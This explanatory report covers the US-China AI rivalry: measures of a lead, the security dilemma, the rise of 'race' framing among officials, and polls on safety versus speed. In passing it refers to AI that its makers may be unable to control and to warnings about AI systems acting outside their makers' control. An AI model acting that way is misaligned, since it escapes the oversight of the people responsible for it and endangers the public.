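# Accepting international tension for a lead in AI: what the public and officials say and do

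## What does it mean to accept international tension for an AI lead?

Governments that want their country to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) often have to decide whether to take a step that may keep it ahead but may also worsen its relations with a rival. The United States, for example, limits the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Such export controls (legal limits on selling goods abroad) may slow Chinese developers, but they also give China a grievance and a reason to respond. A government accepts some international tension for an AI lead when it takes such a step knowing that relations may suffer. A citizen does the same by supporting the step after hearing about that risk.

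Nobody knows in advance how much of a lead a given step will produce, or how badly the rival will react. The question is therefore how much extra danger a person would tolerate for a given increase in the chance of staying ahead.

### Measuring a lead

An AI lead is one country's advantage over others in the most capable AI systems, in the chips and talent behind them, or in deployment, which is the use of AI in firms, armies and public services. The definition is broad because no country is ahead in everything.

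Even comparing the quality of American and Chinese models doesn't clearly show who leads. Arena is a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. In May 2023 the best American model had more than 1,300 Arena points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026); by March 2026 the gap was 39 points. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) put the American margin that month at 2.7% and described the gap as "effectively closed". Which country produced more models in 2025 depends on which models are counted. United Nations University gives the United States 50 notable models and China 30. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, examines 164 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) from that year and attributes 79 to Chinese organisations and 68 to American ones.

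The United States looks well ahead in computing power, with more than 5,400 data centres, over ten times as many as any other country, according to United Nations University. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly every leading AI chip, so the American advantage depends on factories that the United States doesn't control. Talent is harder to measure, but as a rough proxy, China's share of the world's 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

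Deployment may be the worst of these measures of an AI lead. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that a growing number of American companies run on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and operate. A high American adoption rate therefore partly reflects the success of Chinese models. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. CEPA's *Who Is Winning the AI Race* concludes that the answer "depends on what you measure", and puts Ukraine ahead in battlefield adoption.

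*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead, and each might enter a confrontation expecting to win.

### From lost cooperation to war

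International tension is strain between states, and it covers outcomes of wildly different cost. From the cheapest to the most expensive, they run roughly as follows:

1. Scientific cooperation dries up. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has worked with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019, and CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. A hostile turn puts exchanges like these at risk.
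2. The rival retaliates in trade, by withholding goods that the first country needs or closing its own market.
3. Both sides start an arms race, each building military AI because the other does.
4. One side sabotages the other's AI programme, most plausibly by cyberattack.
5. The two go to war.

The steps are ranked by severity, but states needn't take them in order. For example, a state could launch a secret cyberattack long before any open arms race.

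*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars mostly decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. A country that builds AI for hospitals and warehouses, for example, isn't arming itself. But the rivalry can still make both countries less safe, as *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) points out in its discussion of military AI.

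Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that tension would reach the top of the list. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) as science fiction, cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres over seemingly harmless research. But they don't rule it out, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government that saw a rival on the verge of a decisive advantage might do so again. They also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where many of the chips are made, more likely to end in war. These arguments rest on history and logic, since nobody has yet observed such a case.

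### Two prices that people run together

"The cost of racing" sounds like a single thing, but a country can pay for its lead in two separate ways.

One downside of pursuing a lead is less safety testing at home, because developers release systems sooner and governments demand fewer checks. The danger then comes from the technology itself, which may cause damage or be impossible for its makers to control. That danger would exist even if the rival country were perfectly friendly.

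The other downside is a more hostile rivalry abroad. The danger comes from how another state responds, and it would exist even if every AI system worked exactly as its designers intended.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of CISS argues that the language of a race has separate domestic and international effects. Domestically, it makes speed the priority and pushes work on risk down the list. Internationally, it feeds mistrust, so that policymakers interpret even precautionary measures as offensive moves. In that climate, a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

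A government can accept international tension without accepting more safety risk at home, or the reverse. It could test its own AI systems strictly while cutting its rival off from chips, or scrap its testing rules and leave trade alone. But tension and safety risk increase each other. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research and encourages secrecy about the risks. Fear of the rival can also make cutting corners at home look reasonable. They quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wrote a 2025 paper on AI strategy, that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind.

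That warning is about unsafe AI, so it doesn't show whether the same officials would accept a worse relationship with China. Whether someone would accept one is weak evidence of whether they would accept the other, because a person could refuse to gamble on safety and still favour tough chip controls, or support deregulating AI and still want to avoid tension with other countries.

### The security dilemma

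Trying to stay ahead can make a rival hostile even if the leading country means no harm. The standard explanation in international relations is the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defines as a situation in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe.

No world government can enforce promises between states. A state can't be sure what another intends, and even a peaceful neighbour may have a different government in ten years, so the state builds some new capability to protect itself. The neighbour can see the capability but not the motive behind it, so it feels less safe and responds in kind. The first state takes that response as proof that it was right to worry. Both have now spent money without becoming any safer.

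Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet able to do this could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain saw it as a weapon against Britain. Jervis calls this view half correct. The German navy was meant for use against Britain, but the British overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to British ships. Real cases often combine a misunderstanding with a genuine conflict of interest.

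According to Jervis, the process is driven most strongly by fear of the consequences of holding back while the other side does not. He cites the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. The same disagreement runs through AI policy, where anyone who believes that second place is fatal will accept almost anything to avoid it.

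The dilemma isn't equally strong everywhere, and Jervis offers two tests of how strong it is.

The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a rival spends a dollar on forces that could attack, and less than a dollar of defence cancels them out, each reaction is smaller than the one before and the race slows to a stop. In an invented example where each response is half the size of the move that provoked it, an initial build-up of 100 leads to additions of 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and the total never passes 200. If every response has to be larger than the last move, the total grows without limit. When attack has the advantage, the side that strikes first also gains, so waiting is dangerous and a crisis can become a war that neither side wanted.

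Beliefs matter here as much as facts. In 1914 most European leaders thought that attackers had the advantage, and they acted on that belief before trenches and machine guns proved them wrong.

The other test is whether states can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. A fortress, for example, can't be used to invade, so neighbours have little reason to fear it. When states can see the difference, peaceful ones can recognise each other and get some warning when another begins to arm for conquest. Jervis thinks a clear difference nearly abolishes the dilemma, while an advantage for defence only softens it.

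Together the tests give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can't tell attack from defence** | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists but is milder. Most of history looks like this. |
| **Rivals can tell attack from defence** | No dilemma, but aggression can still pay. States get some warning. | The safest case. |

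A country might train an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws and say that it wants to use the model to repair its own power grid. A rival would then have to decide whether to worry.

The evidence on the first test is mixed. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) says that attackers have long had the advantage in cyberspace, because a defender must protect everything and an attacker needs only one way in, but that AI has traditionally helped defenders cope. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* expects attackers to gain in the short term, because defenders are slow to adopt new tools, and defenders to gain in the long term. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions the value of an overall verdict, because "the balance" can refer to the damage done, the difficulty of an attack or several other things. It proposes asking instead whether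 AI is shifting conditions toward attackers or defenders.

The second test gives a clearer and less comforting answer. A list of a power grid's flaws can be used to repair the grid or to shut it down, and the data centre that produces the list looks the same from outside either way. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) uses the term "dual-use distinguishability" for how easily a state can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. This is plainly difficult with general-purpose AI. A commentary in China-US Focus similarly argues that intentions are hard to verify because AI systems are opaque and change quickly.

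That puts AI in the top row of the table, but it is unclear which column it belongs in. If governments come to believe it belongs in the left column, they may act on that belief, whether or not it is right.

### Valuing a lead and paying for it

Jervis notes that people who agree about the facts can still differ about "the price they are willing to pay" for more security. This willingness can be either stated, meaning what people say they would accept when asked, or revealed, meaning what their decisions show they accepted.

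Statements and decisions both have problems as evidence of whether people accept international tension. Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers and may never have thought about the subject before. Decisions are more serious but harder to interpret. An official who signs an export control may have weighed the rival's anger and accepted it, or may not have expected any. Ordinary citizens hardly ever make such decisions, so most evidence about the public has to come from what people say.

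A person can also consistently value a lead highly and refuse to accept tension for it, because a given step only somewhat improves the chance of keeping the lead. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that somebody values the lead at 10 points and counts a war as a loss of 1,000. A proposed step raises the chance of keeping the lead by five percentage points, which is worth half a point. It also raises the chance of war by one in a thousand, which is a loss of one point. This person should oppose the step, even if they badly want their country to win. If they thought the step raised the chance of keeping the lead by twenty percentage points, they should support it, because that gain would be worth two points.

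The person's values are the same in both cases, and only their belief about what the step achieves has changed. A survey that covers only whether leading in AI is important therefore reveals little about whether people accept tension for it. A trade-off question, in which people must give up some of one good to get more of another, reveals more, but a refusal may mean only that the respondent doubts the step would work.

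### Who counts as an official

Officials are people who hold or have held public office or government posts, whether elected or appointed, local or national. They are a varied group, and there are good reasons to expect them to disagree with one another.

Town councillors deal with AI when a data centre needs land and electricity, or when the benefits office uses AI software. They don't conduct foreign policy, and they may know little more about China than their voters do. National legislators vote on export controls and military budgets, but they also have to defend those votes in public, where looking weak towards a rival may hurt them more than looking reckless. Security staff spend their careers studying what rivals might do, which could make them readier to accept tension. It could equally make them warier, since they would have to manage a crisis and they know how military systems fail.

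Surveys of security practitioners complicate this further, because practitioners and officials are overlapping but different groups. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, set out to survey policymakers, military planners and technical experts, and technical experts may never have worked for a government. A finding about one of these groups is a poor guide to the others.

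## How did AI policy come to be described as a race between nations?

How much tension someone will accept for a lead depends on what they think the lead is worth. People in Washington usually argue that it is valuable by calling AI a race. This race framing presents AI policy as a contest between nations that one side will win and the other will lose. It spread quickly, with a Google search for "AI arms race" returning fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by 2018.

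### The first warnings

In the autumn of 2016 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the first congressional hearing devoted entirely to AI. His opening remarks, published in full by his office in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, mostly concern medicine, self-driving cars and economic growth. Near the end Cruz called the United States "the preeminent leader in developing artificial intelligence" but warned that this "could soon change", citing a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese internet firms intended to compete head-to-head with American ones. He said that ceding leadership to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" would put the country at a technological disadvantage and "could also have implications for national security".

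Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* treats those remarks as an early case of race framing and quotes Cruz as saying "grave implications". The published text of the remarks contains neither "grave" nor "race", though he may have added "grave" aloud. Cruz later used much stronger language, saying after a hearing with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman that losing the AI race to China would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

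China's cabinet, the State Council, released the country's national AI plan in July 2017, the year after Cruz spoke. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" in which China should build a "first-mover advantage". The plan sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and says China should be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Americans who say that China set out to lead in AI can therefore cite the Chinese government's own plan.

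But the State Council was writing for a country that was behind in AI. It listed what China lacked, including high-end chips and original results in core algorithms. It also discussed population ageing, health care and industrial upgrading at length, and told officials to minimise risks while developing AI "vigorously".

That November Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told a security conference that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology firms, includes the forecast in *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline of such statements. In March 2026 the best American models were still slightly ahead.

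### How big a lead is enough?

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Schmidt as chair. Its *Final Report*, published in 2021, is the most thorough early case for treating AI as a contest with China. The report says that American technological predominance is under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They also called it a competition over values, because China was using AI for surveillance and repression.

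The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence put limits on the competition. In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, it warned that dramatic steps to cut ties with China "could be costly for Americans and reverberate across the world", and it proposed a regular high-level dialogue between the US and Chinese governments. The commission also wanted China and Russia to promise that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Its target for chips was to stay "at least two generations ahead of China".

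Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that kind of target the following year. In July 2021 he had said only that long-term American leadership in technology "is not assured" (White House, 2021). In September 2022 he spoke at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank whose first report had just warned that the United States could lose the technology competition with China. He recalled that the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead". He said this no longer suited the times and "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

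Sullivan was talking about "certain technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips" rather than AI as such, though earlier in the speech he had put AI among the computing technologies he expected to matter most in the coming decade. Still, the change is large, because a government that wants the largest possible lead, rather than a lead of two generations, always has a reason to add another restriction. Sullivan praised the technology restrictions on Russia for the harm they had done, but he didn't discuss how China might respond if it faced restrictions too. The administration imposed sweeping chip controls on China the next month.

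### From chips to "dominance"

In November 2024 the goal of the race became artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the top recommendation of 32, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The commission only advises Congress. Its report also describes the United States and China as "neck and neck", as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, but that description is about emerging technologies in general and doesn't establish that China was racing to build AGI.

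Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended the proposal by saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power.

In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). People who quote the line often leave out his qualification. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes him as saying that this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". His main target was European regulation, and the line about winning names no opponent, but elsewhere in the speech he accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI for censorship and surveillance (*VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). The United States did not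 join the more than 60 nations that signed a joint statement at the summit, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

The White House AI Action Plan followed that summer. It begins by stating that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The plan's reason, quoted by Roll Call, is that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan calls for less regulation, faster construction of data centres and more government use of AI, especially by the military.

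By 2026, some officials were describing the race in moral terms. In June, Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, said AI was an economic and a national security race, "but I think it's a moral race for our country". At the same event, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain". Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead. All three statements appear in the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

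### The argument behind the slogan

Taken together, these documents contain an argument for accepting more danger to stay ahead. It needs four premises:

1. The lead matters.
2. The country can lose it.
3. Losing it would be worse than whatever may go wrong because of speed.
4. If the country is cautious, its rival won't be.

If any of these premises is false, the argument is much weaker. For example, if a rival would match American caution, both countries could slow down without either losing its position. The officials gave far more reasons for some premises than for others.

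| Premise | Who gives reasons for it | Who asserts or assumes it |
|---|---|---|
| The lead matters | National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence: AI gives an advantage in every field, civilian or military. Sullivan: a few technologies will decide most of a country's success. The Action Plan: the largest ecosystem sets the standards. | Banks, Bessent |
| The country can lose it | Cruz: Chinese firms want to compete head-to-head. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence: China has the talent, resources and ambition. | Sullivan, Bessent |
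| Losing it is worse than the risks of speed | National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, for military AI: people can't react fast enough to attacks that use AI. | Vance, Bessent |
| The rival won't match caution | Bessent, in part: China is willing to talk only because America is ahead. | National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on a ban on AI weapons |

China's 2017 AI plan supports the claim that a lead matters, but not the claim that losing a lead is worse than the risks of moving fast, because the State Council asked for both fast development and risk prevention.

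The argument depends most on the claim that losing the race is more dangerous than rushing, which is also the claim with the least support. Bessent ranks losing above all other dangers without estimating how likely either losing or harm from rushing is. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who opposes AI safety regulation, made the same ranking in an essay that Transformer quotes, calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". They may be right, but to show it they would need to say how much danger a given safety rule removes and how long it delays American developers, because a two-week delay is very different from a two-year one.

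American politicians and companies have taken for granted that China will be reckless with AI. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that Biden's AI order had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". In April 2023 Senator Mike Rounds and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, argued that pausing AI development would help competitors like China. Yet in the same discussion Sankar complained that China was requiring its models to "display socialist characteristics". Those rules show that Beijing will restrict its own companies when it cares enough about the reason. But they protect the state from its critics, so they are not evidence that China would match an American safety test.

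Bessent's remark about talks implies that Chinese restraint is possible and that an American lead is the way to get it. That is a reason to stay ahead, but also to give up some of the lead in exchange for an agreement.

The argument is also incomplete because it weighs the danger of losing against the danger of unsafe AI but leaves out the danger that the rivalry itself gets worse. Of the American documents here, only the 2021 commission's report discusses that danger in much detail.

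### Decisive strategic advantage

The value of a lead in AI depends on how long it would last. Some people in AI policy think the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival could ever overcome it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term. According to Transformer, the idea caught on in Washington after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, along with the beliefs that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly.

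On this reasoning, once AI systems can do AI research, the country with the best ones can use them to build better ones, so a lead of a few months, which would normally shrink, grows instead. The country would then put its systems to military use, for example by finding flaws in the networks on which its rival's weapons depend, and could stop the rival from ever catching up. The 2021 commission made a milder version of the first step when it wrote that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". Mast described a small-scale version of the second, saying that if America gets a powerful model six days early, it has six days to find and fix holes in its software, and if China gets it first, China has six days to exploit them.

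Anyone who believes this should accept far more tension than someone who doesn't. Take the invented person who counts a war as a loss of 1,000 points, values the lead at 10, and is considering a step that raises the chance of keeping it by five percentage points. The step is worth taking only if

extra chance of war < (gain in the chance of keeping the lead × value of the lead) ÷ cost of war.

With these numbers, the limit is 0.05 × 10 ÷ 1,000, which is 0.0005, or one chance in 2,000. If the same person becomes convinced that the lead would be permanent and values it at 500 points, the limit rises to 0.025, or one chance in 40. They will now accept a risk of war fifty times as high, even though they hate war as much as before.

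If Chinese leaders also believe that whoever is second will stay second forever, they have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader before it is too late. The belief makes a lead seem more valuable, but when both sides hold it, a given step toward that lead is also more likely to cause war than it would be if the rival saw AI as an ordinary industry.

Chinese policy doesn't obviously reflect such a belief. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and Transformer reports no government move to centralise computing power, which a state AGI project would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than American firms. The government's policies are decent evidence of its public priorities, but weaker evidence of what it would do if American companies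 seemed about to build AGI. A secret programme also wouldn't appear in a published plan.

Trump administration officials have disagreed about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction". Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips and software. Selling advanced chips to China looks reckless if the goal is a permanent advantage from AGI, but if the goal is market share, refusing to sell them gives Chinese chip makers a market. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also wants to win the race but favors the opposite policy from Sacks. He has accused the administration of "ceding our advantages in the AI race" by allowing some chip sales.

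### Companies or security officials?

According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, "industry-motivated actors" have been the main people to use the idea of an arms race since the mid-2010s, and they have used it to resist regulation. For example, in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 twelve former security officials argued in a public letter that antitrust law would help China, and a week later their ties to large technology companies came out. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's investment firm told Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

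Some companies also had a financial interest in describing AI as a race. Transformer repeats a New Yorker account in which Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, a government commission recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI.

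These cases show that companies have used the framing, but not that they invented it. The AI Now Institute built its timeline to show how people use race talk against regulation, so it can't be used to estimate what share of such talk comes from companies. The timeline also includes directors of the CIA and the FBI, and it starts in November 2017, a year after Cruz's hearing and several months after China's plan.

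Drawing on reporting by WIRED, Transformer instead traces the chip controls to a few officials who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, and in the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford. Part of the motive, on this account, was the fear that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate permanently. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded the research centre.

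Lobbying is a poor explanation for the chip controls, because they deprive American companies of a huge market. The AI Now Institute itself points out that the restrictions left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed tighter controls.

Many of the people involved have both security concerns and commercial interests in AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for export controls because he fears what China could do with powerful AI, and the controls would also slow his Chinese competitors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, data centres and energy. Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny both sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which issued its final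 report in 2021. Two other members, Andrew Moore and Eric Horvitz, abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

Most likely, politicians and security officials were worried about China early on, fear of AGI later turned this worry into chip controls, and companies used the worry throughout to ask for contracts and lighter regulation. None of this settles whether the worry is justified, since a company can profit from a true claim.

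### Is the contest real?

There is a strong case that AI is a race between nations. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead, and Chinese developers have since closed most of the gap in model quality. China now leads in AI research publications, according to Futurism's account of Stanford's 2026 report. AI has military uses, and the American and Chinese governments want different things from the technology. Stephan Lang, a former American diplomat, told Roll Call that China uses data to monitor its citizens and networks to suppress dissent, and that countries which buy American systems are more likely to adopt American approaches to privacy. People can prefer that outcome without believing that a lead in AI would give either country a decisive strategic advantage.

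A real competition doesn't have to be a race, though. A race has a finish line, and experts who spoke to Roll Call couldn't see one in AI. Even the 2021 commission, which wanted America to win, wrote that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". Countries have competed in trade and science for centuries without anyone winning permanently. If AI is like that, being second in a given year does a country real harm, but it can recover, and it should give up for a lead roughly what a few years of that lead are worth.

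Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, accepts that "the competition itself is real" but calls the race framing "incomplete". He objects that politicians use it to "unlock" policies they ought to defend separately. In January 2026 alone, House Republicans invoked the race to support environmental waivers for mineral refineries and new energy supplies for data centres. Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, complained the same month that his colleagues "just keep saying it", and asked what strategies they had.

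## Will the public give up safety to keep the lead?

Politicians often cite the race with China as a reason to avoid AI safety rules. Most Americans agree that their country should lead in AI, but when pollsters make them choose between safety rules and speed, they choose the rules, usually by a wide margin. It is less clear how much of the lead they would actually give up, or whether the issue affects their votes.

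### How much do Americans value the lead?

In spring 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, asked 2,000 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it is for the United States to lead the world in developing and using AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% gave a 10 and 72% gave at least a 6. The same year the polling company Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank at whose summit Sullivan called for the largest possible lead. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

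A year later the number looks much lower. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important.

The three figures count different answers, so they don't show that support collapsed. RAND's 72% includes people who gave a 6, which is barely above the middle of the scale. Counting only 9s and 10s lowers RAND's figure to about 45%, close to the 43% who answered "very important" in Pew's survey. Adding Pew's "somewhat important" answers raises its figure to 77%, close to Gallup's 79%. These similarities don't prove that opinion held steady, because the questions differ and a 9 out of 10 isn't the same as "very important."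 Measuring a trend would require asking the same question at least twice.

Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that Americans used AI more in 2026 than in 2025 but had become less optimistic about its effects on jobs and the economy. These changes could have opposite effects on support for American leadership in AI. RAND found that people who knew more about AI applications rated American leadership as more important, even after allowing for sex, age and education. But people who are less optimistic about AI might see less point in leading.

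Americans value a lead in AI, but many of them value other goals of AI policy more. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC. About 8 in 10 adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government, and about as many said this of protecting workers. Slightly less than half said it of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. This poll is more useful here than RAND's survey because it asked about several goals at once. RAND concludes that Americans think winning the race should be "a top national priority", but its survey can't show that, because someone who rates AI leadership at 10 might also give a 10 to cheap housing and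 clean water.

How much Americans value leadership in AI varies widely by party, sex and age. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The figure was 50% for men and 36% for women. Age made the largest difference, with 56% of people aged 65 and over saying this but only 26% of those under 30. The under-30s were also the only group Pew reports in which more people dismissed the lead as unimportant (36%) than called it extremely or very important.

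Many Americans don't think their country has a lead to keep. Pew found that 36% believe China is more advanced in developing AI, 12% believe the United States is, 18% call them about equal and 33% aren't sure. Even among Republicans, only 17% put the United States ahead. Comparisons of model quality, however, put American models slightly ahead. Only 15% of Gallup's respondents were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025).

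These beliefs affect what the polls on safety mean. A person who thinks China is already ahead isn't giving up an American lead by choosing stricter rules, though they may be giving up a chance to catch up.

### Choosing between safety and speed

In its 2025 survey, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 79% among both Republicans and independents, and 88% among Democrats. The parties were much closer on the rules than they later were on the importance of leading in AI.

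In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether they preferred a careful approach to AI that manages risks to the United States or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose the careful approach and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement. Men, Republicans and voters over 65 were more likely than others to choose rapid advancement, but most people in every group still chose the careful approach.

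The polling firm Change Research asked about this trade-off most directly. In April 2026, it asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that might make the United States lose its lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still wanted the rules. Support was lower among Republicans than among Democrats and independents, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In March 2025, when the firm had described the risk as American companies becoming less competitive globally, a majority in each party supported stricter rules. Republicans may care more about losing to China than about companies losing business, but the surveys were a year apart and something else may have changed.

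The most recent polls followed a summer of warnings about AI systems acting outside their makers' control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. AP-NORC found the same month that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Republicans (54%) and Democrats (76%) thought it was developing too quickly.

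CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a September survey of 2,051 adults. The survey found that Americans want to slow AI development but that very few want to stop it. Most respondents also said that the United States must develop AI faster than China.

Similar results go back at least two years. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI development to be more cautious, polled 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The poll defined the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, which many people who want to beat China would also choose.

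### What the wording does

Pollsters have to decide what goes on each side of a choice, and this can determine who wins. Here are three examples:

| Poll | One option | The other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, to manage risks to the United States | Advance rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
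| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Keep powerful AI from America's enemies and maintain its strategic advantage | Give developers freedom to innovate and bring the benefits of AI to the public | 71% to 17% |

Gallup's wording makes the rules easy to choose. It combines AI safety with data security, so someone who only worries about a stolen bank password will choose the rules. "Maintaining" rules also sounds less drastic than introducing them, and Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind. The downside it gives is a slower pace, which people may not have connected with losing to another country.

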